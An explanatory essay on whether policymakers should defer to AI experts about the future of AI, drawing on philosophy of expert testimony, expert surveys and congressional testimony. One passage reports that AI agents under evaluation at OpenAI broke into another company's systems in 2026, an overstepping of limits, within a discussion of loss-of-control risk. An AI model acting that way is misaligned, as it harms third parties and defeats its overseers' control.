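# Should policymakers defer to AI experts about the future of AI?

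## The question and the people it concerns

Governments have to make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone knows how far the technology will go. Most lawmakers and officials cannot work out its future for themselves, so their views on it have often come from AI researchers, company leaders and think tanks. Whether they should rely on these sources is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about when a person who cannot settle a matter may take someone else's word for it.

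On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for making the reduction of human extinction risk from AI "a global priority," alongside work on other dangers to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Professors who study pandemics or climate change also signed, as did a former president of Estonia.

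Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres discussed the warning at a press briefing. In the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he says that the alarm over generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) is loudest from the developers who designed it. He says that "these scientists and experts" have declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously." He also said he would look favorably on an international AI agency modeled on the one for atomic energy.

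The claim changed as it was repeated. The signatories had said where a risk belonged on a list of priorities. The Center's headline described that risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War," Guterres reported this as a declaration by experts, and the headline of Massoud (2023), *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, presented it as a warning from Guterres himself. Each could pass the claim on without examining the reasons for it.

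Guterres was not simply credulous. The briefing was mainly about false information online, and he insisted that fears about future AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. He also remarked that AI developers were asking for regulation, but that it was not clear exactly what some of them meant. But in his opening remarks he gave no hint that other experts disagreed, and the political scientists Fisher and Severini fault him for this in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Some people in the field expected advanced AI to be a great good, and others doubted that it would transform society at all. Marc Andreessen, a prominent investor in AI, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* that same June. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who has written a standard short introduction to AI, had already described herself as a skeptic about runaway machine intelligence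 and such long-range thinking. Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, though that is weak evidence of what they thought.

The same situation has since recurred, with higher numbers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures in the field stood behind the warning. An official who hears such a figure cannot check it, and waiting for proof carries its own risk. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's new scientific panel on AI holds that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but that clear evidence may arrive too late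 to use.

### What policymakers might defer about

Someone defers to an expert when they adopt or act on a view because the expert holds it, rather than because they have judged the reasons for it themselves. The AI trajectory is how capable AI will become, how fast, how widely people will use it, and how it will affect society. The question is whether policymakers who do not know enough to work out the AI trajectory themselves are justified in deferring to AI experts about it. Philosophers call a person in that position a novice. The term refers to a person's knowledge of a particular subject, so a finance minister or a Nobel-winning chemist may be a novice about AI.

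Policymakers also defer to experts about what AI can do now and about what governments should do, and it is easy to move between these questions without noticing. Claims about present abilities are the easiest to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and a government that doubts this can have the test rerun. No one can yet test a claim about AI in 2035 this way. The same report projects that general-purpose AI will improve across many specialized fields by 2028–2030, but notes that experts disagree about the size and timing of those advances.

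Advice on what to do also depends on how one weighs benefits against harms and on who bears them. The 2023 statement combined a forecast and advice in one sentence. A reader could accept that AI might one day cause human extinction and still think that public money should go first to preparing for the next pandemic.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the 40 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who come from all regions of the world, separated what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do later. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A policymaker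 can rely on the panel's account of the break-in much as a court relies on a forensic report, but deferring to anyone's account of the next ten years needs defending.

Much of the dispute about AI's trajectory concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fisher and Severini define AGI loosely as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of different tasks. This definition doesn't specify which tasks, how many, or whether the AI must also be affordable. Surveys need a more precise definition. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, defines two milestones similar to AGI. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" has arrived when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better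 and more cheaply than people. The first definition explicitly concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The two sound nearly equivalent, yet researchers gave much later dates for full automation. So a minister who hears that "experts expect AGI" by some year learns very little without knowing which definition the experts were given.

### Who counts as an AI expert

Fisher and Severini describe the AI expert community, to whom policy leaders have often deferred, as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. For example, when they wrote, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running Microsoft's AI division while holding a fellowship at a Harvard policy center. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to the US Congress about AGI in 2024 as a director at a Washington think tank.

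People within and around this community know different things. Machine-learning researchers understand how AI systems learn and where they fail. Leaders and staff of the AI laboratories see new systems before outsiders do and know what their companies plan to build. Safety researchers study how AI could escape control or do serious harm. Economists also have relevant expertise, since the trajectory includes how quickly firms adopt a technology and what happens to wages and output when they do. Forecasters may know little about AI, but they have practice in putting probabilities on events and checking whether they were right. No one in these groups is an authority on the whole trajectory. A researcher who can explain why a training method works may know no more than a well-read civil servant about how fast hospitals will adopt the resulting system.

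The advice a government gets can depend on which experts it consults. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers about whether AI will take over AI research and speed up its own progress. Most saw the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading laboratories. The sample is too small to show how large this divide is among AI researchers generally. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed a much larger group and found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The typical panelist, however, expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. The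 mix of professions may therefore matter less than whether a government listens mainly to the leaders of a few companies.

The word "expert" is also ambiguous. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert in the objective sense has more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a subject than the great majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. They must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Someone is a reputational expert if many people credit them with this kind of expertise, even if those people are mistaken.

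In many fields, reputation tracks expertise closely enough that no one needs to distinguish them. Engineers whose bridges fall down, for example, tend to lose their reputations. Beliefs about the long-run future of AI cannot yet be checked in this way. Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which are the ones its students most want answered, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone with a thorough grasp of the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, even if they turn out to be largely wrong on the primary ones. Many people are plainly experts on AI's future in this weak sense, since they know the test results, the trends and the arguments on each side. But a novice in 2026 cannot tell from their standing whether any of them is an expert in the strong sense, with mostly true beliefs about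 what AI will become. Hinton's prizes, for example, are excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but weaker evidence that he is right about how AI will affect humanity.

### Three records of expert opinion

Three projects have tried to find out systematically what experts think, which is an improvement on counting signatures.

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The group invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered.

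The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI or on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The institute asked them to estimate threats to humanity and then try to persuade one another.

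The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and surveys it every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy work, and also questioned superforecasters and members of the public.

How these projects choose people bears on Goldman's distinction. AI Impacts avoids picking out famous names by inviting every author it can reach at six venues, and its invitation does not mention risk. About 15% of those it reached in 2023 replied. Publishing at such a venue shows that a person can do AI research, and AI Impacts treats this as a reason to ask that person about the future. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates. She still defends asking, because every policy already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people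 are often better than one official's unstated assumption.

Murphy and colleagues sought out the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They looked for heavily cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, employees of well-funded AI companies, research staff at influential institutions and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. These criteria select for reputation, which is the right basis for learning what governments are likely to hear. The superforecasters on the panel qualified by accuracy, most of them by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, but they earned that record largely on geopolitical questions. The panel's organizers decide in advance what will count as a correct answer and tie part of the pay to accuracy, which ordinary opinion surveys don't do. Over time this should show which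 panelists deserve their reputations, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

There are two main reasons for deference. First, AI experts know more about the technology than the officials who must regulate it. Guterres admitted at the 2023 briefing that states find it hard to compete with technology companies on scientific and technical ground. Second, regulation needs the cooperation of the companies and scientific bodies that develop AI, which gives governments a practical motive to work from a picture of the future that developers recognize, even if that picture is doubtful. One objection to deference is that the experts are divided, so a novice must first decide which ones to follow. The other is that their forecasts rest partly on general beliefs about history and progress, and on the interests of people whose money, careers or influence depend on what others expect of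 AI, rather than on technical knowledge alone.

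## What it means to defer to an expert

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to run most office work unsupervised by 2035, and a panel of AI experts tells her the chance is 50%. Advising her to "defer" gives her little guidance unless we also specify how far she should move her estimate and what she should do with her reasons for the original 10%.

In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip finds it hard to deny that expert testimony deserves significant weight. Philosophers disagree about the stronger view that a layperson who can identify the experts should set aside their own judgment and believe whatever the experts say. There are several positions between ignoring the panel and obeying it, and the minister would arrive at different numbers by following them.

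### From evidence to preemption

The mildest form of deference treats the panel's report as one piece of evidence among others. The minister can then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. She estimates how much likelier the panel would be to report 50% if the development were coming than if it were not. Her 10% amounts to odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks the report is three times as likely when the development is coming, her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If she thinks it is nine times as likely, they become 9 to 9, or 50%. So she can end up agreeing with the panel just by weighing evidence, if she considers its report very strong evidence.

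Few real officials could reason this way. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, writes with policymakers in mind and points out that the minister would need to judge in advance how likely the panel was to give each possible figure on each possible question. Her original 10% would also still affect the answer. Roussos asks why the guess of someone who knows little about a subject should have that influence once a reliable expert has spoken.

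A simpler method is to average the two figures, giving more weight to the panel's. If the minister gives the panel's figure 80% of the weight and her own 20%, she arrives at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The strongest form of deference is preemption, in which the expert's view replaces the policymaker's own reasons. She adopts the expert's 50% and gives no weight to whatever led her to 10%.

### The argument for preemption

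Preemption began as an idea about political authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. He answers, roughly, that an authority is justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) carries this over from action to belief. If I recognize someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something gives me a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. If they had believed the opposite, I would have had the same kind of reason to believe the opposite. One of her examples is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows she is late for work but does not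 weigh that against the law.

Deferring to an expert is less servile than it sounds, because the layperson has to judge whom to trust. Zagzebski (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones by believing what they believe than by working the matter out myself. I am also justified if I conscientiously judge that beliefs I take from them are more likely to survive my own later reflection than beliefs I form myself.

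Raz argues that an expert's judgment should replace one's own reasons, rather than just be given a lot of weight, because anything short of replacement lowers one's success rate. Suppose that the panel gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the minister gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, with the panel right on 32 of these and the minister on 12. If she always sides with the panel, she gets 80 right. Now suppose she leans toward the panel but still overrules it in 11 of the 44 disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which ones. She can expect to gain 3 correct answers and lose 8, which leaves her with 75.

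Zagzebski also cites experiments with a colored light, which Lackey recounts in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. The light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by predicting green about three-quarters of the time, and they are right only about 63% of the time. Someone who follows a good expert on most questions but not all makes the same kind of mistake as these people.

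### Lackey's objections

Lackey accepts that experts often know much better than the rest of us, but denies that this supports preemption. Her first reason is that even a recognized authority may say something outrageous. If a pastor whom I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men, preemption requires me to set aside everything I know to the contrary. Zagzebski replies that absurd advice can show that the adviser is no authority after all, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that the patient can only recognize the advice as absurd by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, and preemption rules out that comparison.

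Defenders of preemption can narrow this gap. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's proposal that laypeople may always use reasons from outside an expert's field to decide whether that person is still an authority. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that an argument contains a logical mistake, or that a claim has implications that another discipline has shown to be false. A minister could therefore stop trusting an AI forecast because it requires more electricity than her energy department thinks anyone can generate. On this view, she would still not be weighing her own opinions about AI against the panel's.

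Lackey replies to the argument from success rates that someone who follows the experts except when she knows they are wrong will do better than someone who always follows them. The minister in the example loses five answers only because she is no good at spotting the panel's mistakes. Lackey also extends the exception to cases where the expert's claim is highly doubtful. This is less secure, because it helps only if the layperson's doubts are more reliable than the expert in the cases where she acts on them. Many true claims in science once sounded absurd, and a minister's feeling that a forecast about AI is far-fetched may reflect only what she is used to.

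A person could always follow the expert without preemption, by keeping all her own reasons and finding each time that the expert's word outweighs them. Her answers would be the same either way, but the difference would matter if she later lost faith in the expert. Lackey argues that a person who has let an authority replace her reasons will probably have stopped gathering evidence and listening to opposing views, and so will have little to fall back on. Governments are especially exposed to this danger. A ministry that had relied on one panel for its view of AI for five years might have no staff who knew the case against that view.

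Worsnip thinks Lackey's objections are strongest when a layperson follows a single expert, since it is hard to imagine the great majority of genuine experts agreeing on something absurd. He also describes people who study raw climate data, without the training to understand it, to decide for themselves whether humans are warming the planet. Below some level of competence, adding one's own judgment only makes things worse. Preemption is therefore most plausible where experts agree and the layperson cannot assess the evidence at all. Many officials cannot assess the evidence on technical questions about how AI systems work, but the future of AI also involves economics, politics and public administration, which a minister may know a good deal about.

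### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes that we think of experts as advisers rather than authorities, and that we always treat their testimony as evidence to be weighed with whatever else we have. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict on all the evidence, and the court does not tell them to believe whatever a forensic scientist says.

On Lackey's view, a good adviser not only gives a correct forecast but also explains the reasons for it, answers challenges to it and attends to what the listener needs to know. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so in a hurried conversation. She has not seen the scans. She may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks this makes her statement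 improper. An official who tells a minister that "experts expect this by 2035" after reading only the headline figure is in much the same position.

The minister can still rely heavily on the panel. Lackey compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes almost do the exercise for the client and at other times just watch. A listener who knows very little about the subject may give the expert's word so much weight that she is nearly certain to accept it, but she should always remain able to consider her own reasons.

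The adviser model suits the way governments already take evidence, through hearings and questions. Its weakness is that laypeople can judge explanations more easily than forecasts. Lackey rightly says that even when we cannot tell which expert is right, we can tell which one sets out the issues more clearly. But an expert can explain clearly why AI will transform the economy by 2035 and still be wrong. A minister who hears the explanation learns what the forecast depends on, which is useful for planning, but she may be no better able to judge whether the probability should be 50% or 20%.

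### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Philosophers who work with probabilities have a precise definition of complete deference. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, puts it in a form that he adapts from earlier work by Haim Gaifman. To treat someone as an expert on a claim A is to have probabilities such that

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x.

Here P is my own probability, and the vertical bar means "given that." The formula means that, supposing the expert's probability for A is some number, mine is the same number. For example, if my weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, so do I.

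The equation has to hold for every value of x, so it requires much more than agreeing with one forecast. A minister who would accept a forecast of 50% from the panel but reject one of 99% does not treat the panel as an expert in this sense. Elga thinks we should rarely treat anyone that way. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone crazy. He adds that we shouldn't trust even a perfect adviser absolutely, because we can't be certain of our ability to pick good advisers.

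The definition specifies the minister's final probability but not how she reaches it. She might replace her own reasons with the panel's view, as Zagzebski recommends, or weigh all the evidence and find that the panel's view always outweighs the rest.

In Elga's account, deferring completely to a forecaster means deferring to both her information, because I assume she has all of mine and more, and her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from her information. I can also defer to her judgment alone. Suppose I have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the probability of rain at 5%. I would be foolish to adopt her 5%, even if I trust her judgment completely. I should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga's amended rule sets my probability for A at P′(A | X), where P′ stands for the expert's probabilities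 and X is my extra information.

The minister may be in a similar position. Perhaps she has seen confidential papers showing that several governments are about to ration electricity for data centers, and the panel would lower its estimate from 50% to 20% if it knew. Then she should adopt 20%. Her weighted average of 42% is better than the 50% she would get from preemption, but only because it happens to be closer to 20%. She chose the weights to reflect her general trust in the panel, so they don't account for the rationing.

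Averaging can also move her the wrong way. Suppose the papers reveal a huge public investment in computing, which has raised her own estimate from 5% to 10% and would raise the panel's from 50% to 65% if its members knew. The average is still 42%, although what she has learned is a reason to go above 50%. She would do better to tell the panel what she knows and ask again or, if secrecy prevents that, to ask what its estimate would be if such an investment took place.

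If she has no extra information and no special skill, averaging only adds error. Forecasters often score a probability by the square of its distance from what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the panel is calibrated, so that events it gives a 50% chance happen half the time. On those events, someone who repeats the panel's 50% will average 0.25, someone who says 42% will average about 0.256, and someone who says 10% will average 0.41. Giving a little weight to an uninformed opinion therefore adds little error, far less than relying on it alone.

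The calculation depends on the panel being calibrated, and a single event, such as whether AI transforms office work by 2035, cannot show whether it is. Roussos says that when we defer to experts who may not be calibrated, we treat them as if they were. He defends this as a simple procedure that should usually do better than relying on our own first guess. The equation also needs a single value of x, so the minister cannot use it if half the panel reports 5% and half reports 95%.

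*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows another problem with the usual equation for deference, which leads to contradiction when experts are not certain that they deserve deference. Suppose I am sure that the panel is the right source to follow, but the panel is only 80% confident that it is. If I copy all its opinions, I can no longer be sure that I should copy them. This matters for AI because responsible forecasters, including Katja Grace, express such doubts.

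### Acting on a forecast without believing it

So far the minister has been deciding what to believe, but her job is to decide what to do. Jäger cites the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that deferring about what to do differs from deferring about what to believe. I can obey an official without trusting that the order is the right one, but to believe something on an expert's word I have to trust the expert to be right about it.

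A minister can therefore act on the panel's estimate of 50% while still believing the probability is 10%. Her cabinet may have agreed that every department will plan on the panel's figure, so that the labor ministry and the education ministry don't prepare for incompatible futures. She may also think that an elected government should not stake billions on her hunch. In either case, she defers only in how she acts, which is close to the kind of authority Raz originally had in mind.

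Which probability the minister uses often makes no practical difference. Suppose a retraining program costs $50 million and would avert $1 billion in losses if the development arrives. Judged by expected cost alone, the program is worth funding at any probability above 5%, so she should support it at 10%, 42% or 50%. If the program costs $300 million, the threshold rises to 30%, and her decision depends on whether she defers. If she works out the threshold first, she may not need to decide whether to defer.

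Zagzebski discusses an objection by Arnon Keren. Raz illustrated his argument with an investor who must either sell some shares or keep them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. This may be safer when one disagrees with an expert, since it avoids the risk of a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, so one still does best by following the expert, whether the expert believes, disbelieves or suspends judgment. She grants, however, that a person who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. A minister may suspend judgment about 2035 for as long as she likes, but she still has to decide whether to fund the retraining program, because leaving it out of this year's budget is also a decision.

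### Is a layperson's trust blind?

Whichever form of deference the minister chooses, she relies on people whose reasoning she cannot fully check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this can be rational even though she has no evidence for what she comes to believe, because she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Her reasons are about the expert, so learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. If one person relies on another, who relies on a third, the chain has to end with someone who has examined the matter.

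Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself." A layperson's objection may even be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can accurately judge whether it is. He allows her not to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased or lying. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in it.

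In a later paper Hardwig called this kind of trust "blind." Goldman objects that the word suggests a layperson could never be justified in trusting an expert. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have her own reasons to think that the expert's are good, or better than a rival's. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. He has learned nothing about the cars, but he now has an excellent reason to stop believing the descriptions.

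The disagreement is partly about the word "evidence." Hardwig says that the layperson has evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about, but none for the belief itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* directly attacks the second claim, and Worsnip also considers Hardwig's notion of evidence too narrow. If a reliable person tells me something, that is a reason, in the ordinary sense, to think it true. Bayes' rule treats the panel's report the same way.

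Hardwig is still right that evidence about a speaker has limits. Without learning any computer science, the minister can find out whether the panel's members have worked with the latest AI systems, how they arrived at 50%, and whether their earlier forecasts came true. She may discover that they were poorly placed to judge, for example because they relied on data several years out of date. But if a critic tells her that the panel has misunderstood how AI systems learn, she will probably need another expert to judge whether the critic is right.

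## The argument that experts know more

An official who relies on AI experts will probably say she does so because they know more about AI than she does. Her full argument has four premises.

1. Good AI policy depends on beliefs about the AI trajectory.
2. AI experts know much more about AI than policymakers do.
3. Because of that knowledge, the experts' forecasts of the AI trajectory are more reliable than the policymakers' own.
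4. Policymakers cannot close the gap in knowledge before they have to act.

If all four claims are true, it seems to follow that policymakers should defer to experts. The argument requires only that experts forecast better than the officials who would defer to them, not that they forecast well. But this is still the hardest part of the argument to support.

### Which policies need a forecast

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish policies that are worth having whenever AGI arrives from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. A government benefits from having staff who can evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. Aggressive safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see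 approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it arrives late. In 2024 war games about AGI, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Some decisions can wait for events. A government can tie help for displaced workers to actual job losses, for example. But passing the laws and building the retraining programs takes years, so a government that does nothing until the layoffs begin will be ready in time only if they come slowly. Governments have less time to wait on security, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat from the day it exists. For dangers like this, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. To follow this advice, a minister needs experts to tell her which timelines are plausible, but she doesn't need them to predict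 when AGI will arrive.

### What officials know about AI

People can use AI every day without knowing how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a poll that asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. People who get this wrong may still have sound views about AI in schools, but they will tend to trust fluent answers that are false. The public also has a fairly narrow picture of AI. When Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) asked what technology first comes to mind, about three in ten people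 said chatbots, the most common answer.

The evidence about policymakers mostly concerns how well informed they feel, rather than how much they know. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Of these officials, 52% did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. Their expectations also changed quickly. In 2022, 37% thought AI's overall impact up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one. One year's news seems unlikely to justify so large a change in expectations about the rest of the century, though AI researchers also revised their forecasts sharply in the same period.

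Those surveys are more than three years old, and many officials have since become familiar with chatbots, but the gap remains. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at a Washington think tank, says congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. In AEI's *Can Congress use AI*, a trainer who works with congressional offices reports that some staff are very comfortable with AI tools and others have never used them. Meanwhile, state legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first part of 2026.

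Outsiders may also not know how seriously AI companies take AGI. Helen Toner told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that people in public and policy conversations often treated talk of AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy," while scientists and engineers at the companies trying to build it considered it "an entirely serious goal" (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She said many of them thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the same hearing that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to pursue AGI (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

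The senators could understand this without knowing computer science. They needed to know what the companies intended, and Toner was a good witness on that because she had served on OpenAI's board. But a company can seriously pursue a goal and still fail to reach it. Toner told the senators that she did not know how long society had to prepare, that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect, and that no one had a neutral method for deciding between them. She thought the possibility of human-level AI within a decade or two was reason enough to prepare, and she did not ask the senators to accept the companies' dates.

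Politicians have since become less dismissive. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable that April at which Rep. Eli Crane asked the invited experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. The members of Congress were now taking the subject as seriously as Toner had wanted, but that did not make them better able to judge whether Atkinson was right.

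### What only insiders can see

Many lawmakers at the roundtable were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected customers because it could apparently get past the cybersecurity of major institutions. Outsiders cannot learn what a restricted model can do by reading more. They also cannot study a model that a company has not yet announced, and a new capability will probably exist first inside the company that developed it.

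Companies also keep to themselves some of the best evidence about what will happen next. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up dramatically. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative evidence on how far this has gone is the laboratories' own data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Some improvements in training methods are secret too.

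This advantage is real, but it is mainly one of information, which a government can obtain without adopting the opinions of the people who hold it. Toner asked Congress to make developers of high-stakes AI disclose their test results, safety practices, incidents and internal use of their models. She also proposed licensed auditors, to whom companies could show confidential material. A minister who had such disclosures could ask researchers outside the companies what they would infer from them, instead of having to take insiders' word for both what they have seen and what it implies. When insiders warn of a danger she cannot check, the sensible response is to demand the evidence, and perhaps to take precautions while she waits.

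### Whether governments can catch up

Ministers don't have time to become machine-learning researchers while in office, but a government can hire people who already know the subject. The US Congress once did this well. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports over 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. A policy analyst whom Transformer consulted thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which is a tiny part of US government spending.

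Other bodies do some of this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Germany kept its counterpart to the abolished office, and its parliament was one of the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. Britain lets its AI Security Institute exceed the usual civil service pay limits to compete for talent. Wagstaff (2026), an AI scientist who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes analyzing proposed AI laws and training staff in the US Senate. The gap in the United States is therefore this wide partly because legislators have not funded the expertise needed to narrow it.

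Policymakers can narrow the gap in knowledge between themselves and experts, but they cannot close it. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, think most policymakers have to depend on experts to judge whether an AI technology is safe, but are better served if they also have some understanding of their own. A realistic aim is to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. A senator who relies on a scientist in her own office is still deferring, though to someone who does not work for an AI company. Building this understanding also takes time, and some laboratory leaders expect AGI within a few years. If they are right, Sarma and colleagues warn, many of the preparations that governments could begin now would not be ready.

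Some policymakers already get help from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. A chatbot can explain a technical term in seconds, but an official who asks it what AI will do to the economy by 2035 only gets one more long-range forecast she cannot check.

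### Why knowing AI is not the same as predicting it

Experts who know far more than officials may still lack the kind of knowledge that a particular forecast requires. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products and workflows, and when it begins to change society on a large scale. Computer scientists typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast its economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

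The case for deferring to experts is strongest for forecasts of AI capabilities in the near future. The people who build AI systems know which methods are working, how much computing power their companies have bought and what the next models can already do. They can also draw on some fairly regular trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. More recent data, according to Sarma and colleagues, suggest that the growth may be speeding up. Anyone can extend such a trend, but judging whether it is about to change takes more knowledge, and people inside the laboratories are better placed to do that than policymakers are. Near-term forecasts can also be checked soon,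 so policymakers can find out who was right.

How fast AI spreads through the economy depends on many things AI researchers do not study, including regulators' approval, legal liability, opposition from workers and how long businesses take to reorganize. Productivity in US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but opening an account is much easier than redesigning a hospital around a new technology.

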